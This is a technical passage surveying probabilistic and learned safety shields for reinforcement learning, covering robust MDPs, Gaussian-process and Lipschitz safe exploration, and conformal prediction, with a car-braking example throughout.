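A shield that enforces a probability limit must assume how the policy acts in runs that the shield does not observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy takes the safest actions in those runs, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes that it takes the most dangerous ones.

The optimistic shield adds up the incurred risk,

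Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · [Qmin(sₖ, dₖ) − Vmin(sₖ)].

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, and dₖ is the policy's choice there, possibly a random mixture of actions. Vmin(sₖ) is the smallest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from sₖ, and Qmin(sₖ, dₖ) is the smallest such probability still achievable after the choice. The shield accepts choices until the sum would exceed p − Vmin(s₀), where p is the limit for the whole run. Late braking in the tunnel adds 0.5 · (0.1 − 0) = 5%, which is just within this bound. The same calculation for the bridge gives the same answer, so the shield allows late braking on both roads.

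The pessimistic shield adds up how much safer the policy has been than the most dangerous policy,

Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · [Vmax(sₖ) − Qmax(sₖ, dₖ)],

where Vmax and Qmax are the corresponding largest probabilities. It accepts a risky choice only if this sum is at least Vmax(s₀) − p. On the trip with four obstacles, the policy has to earn 34.4 − 10 = 24.4 percentage points. Braking early at the first three obstacles earns 7.3, 8.1 and 9.0 points, which is exactly enough to allow late braking at the fourth.

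A saturated shield fixes in advance where the policy may take risks. For example, it can allow late braking in the tunnel but never on the bridge, or split the risk by allowing late braking with probability 70% in the tunnel and 30% on the bridge.

| Shield | Late braking in the tunnel and on the bridge | Highest collision probability, limit 5% | What Heck and colleagues prove in general |
|---|---|---|---|
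| Optimistic | Allowed on both | 10% | It never alters a safe policy. The choices it lets through on any one run could belong to a safe policy. |
| Pessimistic | Allowed on neither | 0% | Every policy stays within the limit. It alters a choice only if the choices so far could belong to an unsafe policy. |
| Saturated | Allowed on one, or split between them | 5% | Every policy stays within the limit, and allowing any further policy would break it. |

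The optimistic shield's safety guarantee is very weak. If a car is equally likely to take any of ten roads, the risk limit is 10%, and a manoeuvre is certain to cause a crash, then the incurred risk on each road is exactly 10%. The shield therefore allows the manoeuvre on all ten roads, and the car crashes on every trip.

A saturated shield exists for every finite MDP and every limit, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm that produces one. They approximate it from records of what an agent has tried. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the recorded choices one at a time and permit each one if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The order matters because permitting a useless risky choice early may leave too little of the allowed risk for a useful one later.

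The records can also grow during use, but the shield may change only between episodes. If it changed during a trip, it could add late braking on whichever route the car took, the tunnel or the bridge. Every intermediate shield would be safe, but the policy would still reach 10%.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on three grid worlds and a power-management problem, with a greedy, a cautious and a random agent. On the smaller of two drone tasks, the greedy agent without a shield crashed with probability 24%, above the limit of 20%. A shield that allows no avoidable risk accepted only 21% of the agent's choices. The shield built from existing records accepted 66%, and the crash probability fell to the 20% limit. The shield that started without records accepted 54%, and the crash probability fell to 16%. A δ-shield, an older design that compares the risk of each action with that of the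 safest one available, accepted every choice and left the crash probability at 24%.

With the random agent on the same task, the shields built from records accepted no more than the strictest shield did, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history, so permission for one recorded history seldom helps later. The method needs no unusual hardware, since even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second, and the largest model had 87,000 states. But the method assumes that the designer knows every transition probability exactly.

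### How much data a probability needs

Suppose the designer does not know how often late braking leads to a collision, and 80 of 1,000 test stops on a closed track hit a foam obstacle. The estimate is 8%, but the true probability may be higher. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. With N independent trials and confidence level 1 − δ, the true probability lies within

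η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

of the observed frequency. For 1,000 trials at 95% confidence, η is about 0.043, so the interval runs from 3.7% to 12.3%. With a limit of 10%, a cautious designer has to forbid late braking, although the best estimate is below the limit. After 10,000 trials with the same frequency, the interval runs from 6.6% to 9.4%, and the designer can allow it.

A model has many transition probabilities, and the guarantee requires all their intervals to be correct at once. The standard way to ensure this is the union bound, which divides the permitted error probability δ among the transitions. With 10,000 transitions, an overall confidence of 95% allows each interval an error probability of only 5 in a million. This not quite doubles the half-width for 1,000 trials, from 0.043 to 0.080. Running 1,000 trials for each state-action pair is a bigger burden.

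Hoeffding's inequality gives needlessly wide intervals for rare events, because the width does not depend on the observed frequency. If none of the 1,000 stops ends in a collision, its upper limit on the collision probability is still 4.3%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come directly from the distribution of the number of failures. In the same case, their upper limit is 0.37%.

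Every statistical method needs many runs to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a run fails with probability below one in a million takes about 3 million independent runs without a failure, by the earlier formula for failure-free tests. If each run is a one-hour trip, one car would have to drive day and night for about 340 years.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer additional runs than lowering the permitted failure rate. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence increases the number of runs from 3 million to about 14 million. Lowering the permitted failure rate tenfold, to one in ten million, increases it to 30 million at 95% confidence.

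### Shields for interval and robust MDPs

An interval MDP has an interval of possible values for each transition probability instead of a single number. A robust MDP is more general, with a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state for each state and action. The earlier recursion needs only one change, which is that an imaginary adversary now picks the distribution:

mₕ(s, a) = max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · mₕ₋₁(s′).

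If the sets contain the true probabilities, the result is at least as high as the true minimum risk. A shield that uses this result may block more actions than necessary, but it will not underestimate an action's risk.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build such a shield for a limit on the whole run. Their guarantee has the two-layer form introduced earlier. Let τ be the error permitted for each interval and ψ the number of transitions. Then

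Pr_D [ every policy the shield admits fails with probability at most p ] ≥ 1 − ψτ,

where Pr_D is the probability over the data. The failure threshold p and the confidence level 1 − ψτ do different jobs, and improving one does not make up for the other. Suppose p is 1% and the confidence is 95%. In the 5% of cases in which the data mislead, the theorem says nothing about the policy, which may fail on every run. Averaged over data sets, the failure probability can therefore be as high as 0.95 · 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Lowering p to one in a million would still leave 5%.

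Their shield also avoids the conflict between the tunnel and the bridge. The state includes a violation budget, which is the probability of failure the policy is still allowed. When the policy chooses an action, it must also set a budget for each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these budgets may not exceed the current one. The policy can therefore assign 10% to the tunnel and 0% to the bridge before the road closure determines the route, for an average of 5%. The shield then allows late braking in the tunnel but blocks it on the bridge, where the budget is zero.

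If the data only narrow the probabilities to ranges, the budget allows less late braking. Suppose the car enters the tunnel with probability between 40% and 60%, and late braking fails with probability between 8% and 12%. If the policy reserves the whole 5% budget for the tunnel and none for the bridge, the failure probability in the tunnel can be at most 5% / 0.6 ≈ 8.3% in the worst case. Late braking then fails with probability 12%, so the policy may choose it in the tunnel with a probability of at most about 69%.

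Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield admits is safe for the robust MDP, and that for every safe policy the shield admits one with nearly the same return. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues, which applies to shields that receive only the history and the policy's current choice. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method, the shield also receives the policy's advance plan for dividing the risk. This makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn good risk budgets as well as good actions.

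They compared their shields with one built from estimated probabilities without intervals, on two versions each of a streaming problem, a grid world and a Pacman game. With small to moderate samples, the shield built from point estimates often missed the required safety level. The robust shields met it throughout. They earned lower rewards at first, but came close to the performance of a shield with full knowledge as the samples grew. On a slippery version of Pacman, small samples made the uncertainty sets so large that no shield could meet the limit.

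Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the results are weak evidence that the robust shields are safe. Fifteen episodes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is at most 18%. The experiments are more informative about the point-estimate shield, because a few episodes are enough to reveal frequent failures.

### What the intervals take for granted

All these theorems assume that the set of states is finite and known, and that each state includes everything that affects the transition probabilities. The designer must also know which transitions are possible, because a transition that never appears in the data may still be possible. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the designer knows the full graph of possible transitions, as do Brorholt and colleagues.

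Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also consider an unknown graph, with a known lower limit p_min on the probability of every possible transition. If the lower ends of the intervals for the transitions seen so far add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, which rules out any other transition. For example, if every trial of an action has led to the same next state, about 370 trials rule out any other next state when p_min = 1% and the interval has an error of 5%. The number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/p_min.

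The interval formulas also require independent trials and a number of trials chosen in advance. A thousand stops on one wet afternoon share the same road, tyres and temperature, so they provide less information about late braking in general than the formula assumes. An engineer who keeps testing until the interval looks good enough violates the second requirement, because the test is then more likely to end after a lucky streak. Finally, the probabilities must stay the same between data collection and use, but worn brakes or frost can change them.

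### Where data on dangerous actions come from

Narrowing the interval for late braking requires many trials of late braking. If the true collision rate is 8%, the designer should expect 80 collisions in 1,000 trials. The three approaches to unknown probabilities differ mainly in how they obtain such data.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator, from which they can draw 10 to 20,000 samples for every state and action. Sampling in a simulator causes no real collisions, but their theorem then covers a real car only if the simulator's probabilities are correct.

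Galesloot and colleagues try to improve an existing policy using a fixed record of past operation, with no new interaction and only actions that the shield allows. Where the record contains too few examples, the method keeps the old policy but removes actions the shield rejects. A competent driver rarely brakes late, so the record will contain few examples of late braking, the interval will be wide, and the shield will probably forbid it. This is conservative, but it avoids trying dangerous actions to collect data.

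Their theorem is weaker than a limit on risk over the whole run. It guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that after any allowed action, some continuation has a probability of at least 1 − θ of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. The guarantee does not account for past risk, so risk can still accumulate on the trip with four obstacles. The theorem also assumes that every state has an action that meets the threshold. Some states in the experiments had no such action, and there the shield allowed the actions closest to the threshold.

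They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, the largest a Pacman maze with 118,000 states. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In Pacman, for every data set size, the average over the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average over all unshielded runs. They judged safety mainly from the reward, because only unsafe states had a negative reward. A negative average proves that the policy can reach an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive average may also reach one, because successful runs can outweigh a few failures.

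Brorholt and colleagues collect the data while the agent learns. The agent starts with no observations, and every 1,000 episodes the method updates the estimated model and computes a new shield. A cautious shield can block unfamiliar actions as well as dangerous ones, so the agent never collects the data that would show an unfamiliar action to be safe. In two of the five test environments, an agent that explored using only actions the shield allowed missed better routes for this reason.

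They solve this by letting exploratory actions bypass the shield. At each step, with probability 5%, the agent picks at random from all actions, including forbidden ones. In a 20-step episode there is a 64% chance that this happens at least once, so the method offers no safety guarantee during training. By default, they also use an estimator whose intervals have no guarantee for finite data, because the one with guarantees sometimes stayed too imprecise. The method is a practical way to reduce accidents during learning. In most environments, the agent had about as many accidents as an agent with a shield computed from the true probabilities.

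The final policies' failure rates per run were only loosely connected to the 5% threshold. In an aircraft task, the policies failed in about 8% of runs regardless of the lookahead, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the least risky actions it could find. In a task near a gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps lowered the failure rate from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward also fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

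### Replacing the model with a learned estimate of cost

*ProSh* does not use transition probabilities. It limits the expected discounted cost of a run with a budget much like the one in robust shielding. It checks the budget with a critic, a learned function that estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the policy's proposed mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, giving it just enough weight to meet the budget.

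For example, if one action has cost 1 and reward 1, the other has cost 0 and reward 0, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5, the best policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. A shield that allows no cost would block the rewarding action, while *ProSh* allows it in half of all runs.

The guarantee depends on the critic's largest error Δ over all states and actions. With discount factor γ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by a slack of

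γΔ / (1 − γ).

The denominator magnifies small errors, so an error of 0.01 with γ = 0.99 gives a slack of 0.99. The paper states the constant inconsistently, and the versions in its main safety theorems give a slack of 1.98 or 2, about twice as much.

Whether a slack of 0.99 is acceptable depends on the scale of the costs. In the experiments the cost limit was 5 or 10, so the slack would add 10 to 20%. But if the designer assigns a cost of 1 once, at the first collision, and sets the limit to 0.01, the bound becomes 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. Every policy satisfies this bound because the discounted cost can never exceed 1. Reducing the slack to 0.001 would require a critic whose error is at most about 0.00001 everywhere.

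For a neural network, Δ is usually unknown. Training measures the error on states the agent has visited, while the theorem requires the largest error over all states, including those just before a rare collision. *ProSh* cites results under which the error tends to zero, such as for a table of values with sufficient exploration, but these do not show how large the error is at a given time. The paper's proof that shielded policies can come close to the best achievable reward applies only to deterministic environments, though its bound on cost also covers random ones.

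In six simulated robot tasks, *ProSh* mostly kept the average cost below the limit, including during training, while several competing methods exceeded it. The averages are over three random seeds per task. These results show that the method can work well in practice, but its theorem gives no numerical guarantee without a known bound on the critic's error.

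## Guarantees for continuous dynamics learned from data

In a finite model, a learner can count how often each outcome follows an action because the same states recur. A car almost never returns to exactly the same speed, distance and brake temperature, so a learner with continuous states has to infer what happens in one state from measurements in others.

The shield relies on full braking of at least 6 m/s², but brakes fade as they heat up, so the learner needs a safe temperature limit. Suppose it has measured about 7.4 m/s² at 100, 150 and 200 °C. One curve through these points stays at 7.4 m/s² up to 400 °C, while another drops to zero at 201 °C. No number of further measurements below 200 °C would show which curve is right. To rule out the second, the designer has to assume something about how abruptly braking can change with temperature. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) likewise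 argue in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that safe learning of unknown dynamics is impossible without further assumptions, since even a slight change of policy can lead to drastically different behaviour in a discontinuous system.

Mathematicians call a limit on such changes a regularity assumption. If it only limits differences between states, it can't show that the first test stop is safe, because the learner must already know the value in at least one state. The designer therefore has to supply an initial safe set, which contains states or settings known to be safe before learning starts. For the brakes, this could be 100 °C, where the manufacturer has already tested them. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from a policy that works in a small region. They suggest designing it from a rough physical model, because most such models are accurate near the operating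 point and less accurate further away.

The initial set also limits how far exploration can get. If braking were too weak between 200 and 250 °C but strong again above that, a learner starting at 100 °C could never show that the higher temperatures are safe. Any assumption that allows braking to fall below 6 m/s² at 200 °C also allows it to stay below 6 m/s² at higher temperatures, and the learner is not allowed to test between 200 and 250 °C.

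### How far safety extends from one measurement

The simplest regularity assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, which limits the slope of a function f:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′| for all x and x′.

If a measurement at x gives the value y with an error of at most E, the true value at x′ is at least y − E − L|x − x′|. The learner may therefore treat x′ as safe if this lower bound is at least 6 m/s².

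Suppose the first test stop, at 100 °C, gives 7.5 m/s² and the error is at most 0.1. The true value is then at least 7.4, which is 1.4 above the limit. With L = 0.01 m/s² per °C, stops within 140 °C of the measured temperature are also safe, so the learner may test up to 240 °C.

Suppose the real brakes deliver 7.4 m/s² up to 200 °C and lose 0.01 m/s² for every degree above that, so the true limit is 340 °C. Suppose also that the remaining measurements are exact too, although the learner must still allow for an error of 0.1 m/s². At 240 °C it measures 7.0 m/s², which extends the safe range to 330 °C. At 330 °C it measures 6.1 m/s². The true value could be as low as 6.0 m/s², so the learner stops there, 10 °C below the true limit, without having run an unsafe test.

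Too large an L slows learning. If the designer doubles L to 0.02, the first step covers only 70 °C, to 170 °C. The learner still approaches 330 °C, but in ever smaller steps, and needs nine measurements instead of two to get within 1 °C. Too small an L can cause a collision. If the designer halves L to 0.005, the first step reaches 380 °C, where the brakes deliver only 5.6 m/s². A car that relies on 6 m/s² to stop from 20 m/s then hits the obstacle at 5.2 m/s on the second test.

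The steepest slope between measured points is only a lower bound on L, so an estimate from the measurements can be too low. These brakes don't fade at all between 100 and 200 °C, so measurements in that range would give an estimate of about zero. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) adds that estimating L takes queries to the unknown function, and those queries must already be safe.

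Fiedler and colleagues show that the same proof works under a weaker assumption than a single constant. It needs only a known limit on how far the function can fall over a given distance, and the error limits can differ between states. But the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the number of cells in a finite abstraction.

For dynamics, f is the difference between a known model and the real system. The resulting bounds on f give the disturbance set that hard guarantees need. This set is narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. The guarantee remains hard if L and E are correct.

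### Gaussian processes and the norm of a function

Lipschitz bounds do not account for patterns in the data. If three exact measurements lie on a straight line, a Lipschitz assumption gives no reason to expect a fourth near that line. A Gaussian process, which can use such patterns, is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite number of points have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the influence of a measurement fades with distance.

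After t measurements yₜ, the prediction μₜ and its standard deviation σₜ are

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹yₜ,

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹kₜ(x).

Here Kₜ contains the kernel values between the measured points, kₜ(x) contains those between the measured points and x, and λ is the assumed noise variance. With a fixed kernel, σₜ depends on where the learner measured but not on the values it observed, so a surprising measurement does not increase it.

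A safety proof needs a band that contains the true function everywhere and at all times:

Pr[ |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for all x and t ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the measurement noise, and f is fixed but unknown. Fiedler and colleagues give a value of βₜ that a computer can evaluate, based on earlier theorems. For λ of at most 1, it can take the form

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

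The second term accounts for the noise, and R bounds its size. The first term, B, must be at least as large as the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space consists of weighted sums f(x) = Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, x) and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is Σ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs i and j. Functions that take large values or change rapidly have large norms.

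B serves the same purpose here as L did earlier. For any value chosen at an unvisited state, the function space of the squared-exponential kernel contains a function that takes that value and passes through all the measured points. B excludes such functions when their norm exceeds it. The true function can be any function that satisfies this bound, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that even an adversary could choose it.

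For the brakes, let f be the deviation from 7.4 m/s², let ℓ be 100 °C, and suppose one exact measurement at 100 °C shows no deviation. At a distance r from this point, the band is

±B · √(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)),

and braking is certainly safe while this is at most 1.4 m/s². With B = 2, safety extends 82 °C from the measurement. With B = 4, it extends 36 °C. With B = 1, the formula declares every temperature safe, even 1,000 °C. This happens because a function of norm 1 never exceeds 1 in this space, so the designer has in effect assumed that the brakes cannot fade by more than 1 m/s².

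No value of B is correct for the brakes described above. Their deviation is zero up to 200 °C and then grows, but functions in the squared-exponential space are so smooth that any function that is zero over an interval is zero everywhere. Functions in the space can come arbitrarily close to the real curve, but their norms grow as they get closer. Some Matérn kernels, another common choice, allow functions with corners. The choice of kernel is therefore part of the safety assumption. Fiedler and colleagues point out that even the right type of kernel may exclude the true function if its length scale is wrong.

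### Safe learning of dynamics with a Gaussian process

Engineers had already used such bands to tune the parameters of a controller safely. Berkenkamp and colleagues used them to learn the dynamics themselves, and much later work on safe model-based RL follows their approach. They write the system as

xₖ₊₁ = m(xₖ, uₖ) + g(xₖ, uₖ),

where m is a known model and g is its unknown error. Their notion of safety is that the system never leaves its region of attraction, the set of states from which the current policy always brings it back to a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright.

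To find such a region, they use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, much like an energy. If v falls at every step from every state with 0 < v(x) ≤ c, the set of states with v(x) ≤ c is a region of attraction. Since the learner knows the next state only up to the band, it requires v to fall even at the worst value within the band. It checks this on a grid in which every state lies within τ of a grid point, so v must fall there by an extra margin of

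(L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v) · τ,

where L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy. If the first two are 1 and L_π is 5, a grid with τ = 0.01 needs a margin of 0.07. A more abrupt policy needs a finer grid or a larger margin.

Learning then repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy.
2. Find the largest c for which the check succeeds.
3. Among the state–action pairs from which the system certainly stays in this region, try the one with the widest band.
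4. Update the Gaussian process with the result.

The current policy also serves as the fallback controller, returning the system from the edge of the region.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated region lies within the true region and no experiment leaves the true region. After finitely many measurements, the learner has also explored at least as much as an ideal learner that starts from the same safe set and knows the safe dynamics up to a chosen accuracy. For these guarantees, the designer must supply Lipschitz constants, a bound B on the norm of g, a Lyapunov function and an initial safe policy. The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics and a fully observed state.

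Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, using a known model with too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the learner had a much better neural-network policy and a larger safe region, and the pendulum had never fallen over. They found the proven band too wide for efficient learning, so they set βₜ to 2. They note that this makes the safety condition likely to hold for each state separately but not for all states jointly. The theorem therefore does not cover this run.

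*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to predicted trajectories that end in a safe terminal set.

### The hand-set constant and its consequences

Setting β by hand is common. Fiedler and colleagues examined SafeOpt, a popular algorithm from 2015 that tunes parameters while trying only settings it classifies as safe. They found implementations of SafeOpt and related methods with β fixed at 2, 3 or 4, and none that used a proven value. The safety theorem doesn't cover such constants, though they may work well in practice. Adjusting β by trial and error doesn't solve this, because each error is an unsafe trial, which the algorithm was supposed to prevent.

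They first checked how often the band fails by generating 100 random functions of norm 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With β = 2, the true function left the band somewhere for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so β = 2 worked for some functions and failed badly for others. The test was hard because the measurements covered only a quarter of the interval on which they checked the band, but safe exploration requires the same kind of extrapolation.

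They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function. With β = 2, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting. With the proven formula and the correct norm of 10, none did. With the proven formula and a norm bound of 2.5, 1,338 runs did, although the formula was set to allow at most 1%.

These counts are for the worst of 100 functions. The table gives the wider results. Performance is the value of the algorithm's estimated best setting, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the best possible value is 100%.

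| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, the average is below 1%, but that doesn't make the bound valid, because the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function and an engineer has only one. A cautiously large bound isn't a solution either, since most runs with B = 20 never started exploring.

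More fundamentally, nobody knows how to find B. There are several formulas for the norm, including one that expresses it through the function's frequencies and gives high ones more weight. Fiedler and colleagues review these formulas and find no way to turn realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. A brake engineer may know how fast brakes can fade per degree, but data sheets don't give the norm of the fade function in a kernel's function space. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that it is currently impossible to ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice as long as safety depends on this bound.

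Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO). It uses the rule from the brake example to decide which settings are safe, and the Gaussian process only to choose among them. An incorrect band can therefore slow learning but cannot cause an unsafe trial. If L and the error limit are right, safety is certain, whereas the kernel-based band guarantees safety only with high probability.

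The comparison somewhat favors LoSBO because the experimenters calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with real brakes. They also gave the third SafeOpt variant the true norm, so its comparison with LoSBO is fair, but it does not show that a designer can find a correct L. LoSBO also has no theorem about how much it will eventually explore. The main argument for LoSBO is that engineers can judge a limit on the rate of change from physics or a detailed simulation, which is a good argument even though the limit may still be wrong.

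### Estimating the norm from data

The true norm is usually estimated by the norm of the smoothest function through the measured points, which is always a lower bound. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) suggests multiplying this estimate by a safety factor, and calls finding a reliable bound that isn't too conservative an open problem. For the brakes, every exact measurement up to 200 °C shows zero deviation, so the estimate is zero and remains zero when multiplied by any safety factor.

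Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues developed a more careful estimate of B in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), following their earlier algorithm *PACSBO* (2024). After each measurement, they generate 1,000 random functions that fit the data and choose a B larger than nearly all of the functions' norms. With a stated confidence, this B exceeds the true norm with a stated probability.

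The proof assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes prior knowledge about the true function, although that function is fixed and unknown. The designer also chooses the range of the random coefficients, here −1 to 1. Doubling this range roughly doubles the norms of the randomly chosen parts, so the designer still influences B by guessing the range instead of guessing B directly.

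The guarantee is also fairly weak with the chosen settings, which allow a 10% chance that B is too small and a 1% chance that the band fails for other reasons. The theorem therefore guarantees, with 99% confidence, that all trials are safe with a probability of at least 0.9 · 0.99 ≈ 89%. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low only twice. But these functions also came from random coefficients, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of functions.

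The method stayed safe in six simulated tasks in which SafeOpt often failed when given too small a norm. On a real pendulum, it tuned two controller parameters in 30 trials, all of them safe. It also computes separate norms for small regions around the data, because the steepest changes often occur just outside the safe region. In the system xₖ₊₁ = axₖ, for example, a state of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 after 100,000 steps if a = 0.9999 but grows to 22,000 if a = 1.0001.

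Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm from how its lower bound grows as the measured points become denser. For example, suppose the squared norm of the interpolating function is 3.0 at a spacing of 0.4, 3.5 at 0.2 and 3.75 at 0.1. These values fit 4 − 2.5 · spacing, so the estimated squared norm at zero spacing is 4 and the norm is about 2. For certain kernels, including many of the Matérn family, they prove that the remaining gap shrinks at a rate that depends on the function's smoothness.

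Their method requires noise-free measurements, safe access to the function, and a function smoother than membership of the space alone implies. These requirements suit a function defined by a computation, such as a slow controller that a faster one is to imitate, but not the brakes, because the learner doesn't know how to measure safely at 380 °C. The fit is also still an extrapolation from finitely many points, so it would miss a narrow dip between them.

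Other recent work improves the band without solving this problem. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight band that requires a limit on the size of the noise but no knowledge of its distribution. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) and *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) both still require a known norm bound.

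### Conformal prediction and the learner's own data

Conformal prediction needs no smoothness assumptions. It works with any prediction model, even a bad one. The method measures the model's errors on n cases not used in training, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound on the error in the next case. With 99 test stops and α = 10%, this is the 90th smallest error.

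The proof assumes that the errors at the next stop and the 99 before it are exchangeable, which means that all orderings of the 100 errors are equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but errors at successive moments of one trip usually are not. The designer can instead treat each trip as a single case and use its largest error.

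The result holds only on average over everything that might happen next, so a 90% bound may hold on every cool stop and fail on every hot one if hot stops are rare. As with other statistical methods, guaranteeing a small failure probability requires many cases, here at least 999,999 for a probability of one in a million.

A learner breaks exchangeability when it changes its policy. Suppose the policy brakes early, which keeps the brakes below 200 °C. Over 99 stops, a model that always predicts a deceleration of 7.4 m/s² is never off by more than 0.1, so the shield is set to assume at least 7.3 m/s². The learner then switches to braking later and harder to save time, which heats the brakes to 300 °C, where they deliver only 6.4 m/s². The error is now about 1.0 on every stop, so a bound that was supposed to hold 90% of the time never holds. A car that starts braking from 20 m/s as late as the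 shield allows hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

Training is also likely to push the policy toward such errors, because it favours actions that the model predicts will yield high reward. The predicted reward for late braking is highest where the model overestimates the braking force.

New test cases from the new policy would restore the guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover the runs needed to collect them. Giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new situations helps only if the old policy sometimes reached those situations. Online conformal prediction instead adjusts the bound after each observed error, so that the long-run share of failures approaches a target. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies this method to safe tuning because SafeOpt has no formal guarantee with a hand-picked norm bound. The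 target must be above zero, which is acceptable if a failure means an aborted trial but not if it means a collision.

Lipschitz and kernel bounds remain valid when the learner uses earlier results to decide where to measure next, because they depend on the smoothness of the function, not on how the learner picks its data. Smoothness is hard to check, but the alternative is to assume that the data are exchangeable, and that assumption fails when the learner chooses measurements this way.

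### Neural world models

Gaussian processes are impractical for camera images, so many learners use a neural world model, a network that predicts what will follow a sequence of observations and actions. *RECREG* builds a shield on the world model of DreamerV3, an existing RL system. It trains one policy for reward and a backup policy for safety. Before the agent takes an action, the shield uses the world model to simulate many runs that start with that action and then follow the backup policy for H* steps. The agent takes the action if the share of runs with a violation is small enough, and otherwise follows the backup policy.

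The paper claims safety for this version "under correct model calibration". In its theorem for finite models, this means that the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state must be at most ε′/H* for every state and action. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Such errors can add up to ε′ over H* steps, and ε′ may not exceed the risk allowed at the current step.

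This requirement is extremely strict for a car. Suppose the permitted risk is 1% for a one-hour trip, divided equally among 36,000 steps, and H* is 34 steps, the time needed to stop from 20 m/s. The distance can then be at most 8 in a billion. If the next speed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the mean predicted by a model with the correct spread can be off by only about 2 billionths of a metre per second. If the next speed is not random, any error in the model's prediction, however small, makes the distance 1.

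*RECREG* also proves how many observations are enough in a finite model. For the car, this is about 10¹⁶ visits to every state–action pair, ignoring constants and the number of states. Fewer may suffice, and the designer could allow more risk at a few critical steps and less elsewhere. For the neural version, the paper assumes a sufficiently accurate model. As with the critic in *ProSh*, a low average error does not show that the model is accurate enough.

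Even with a perfect model, it would be hard for the shield to simulate enough runs to estimate an action's risk. At the permitted risk per step, a violation appears about once in 3.6 million simulated runs, and the car has 0.1 s to decide. *RECREG* also assumes that if an action is too risky in the long run, this can be detected within H* steps. That is reasonable for a car that has passed its last braking point, but on a long descent the brakes may take ten minutes, or 6,000 steps, to overheat.

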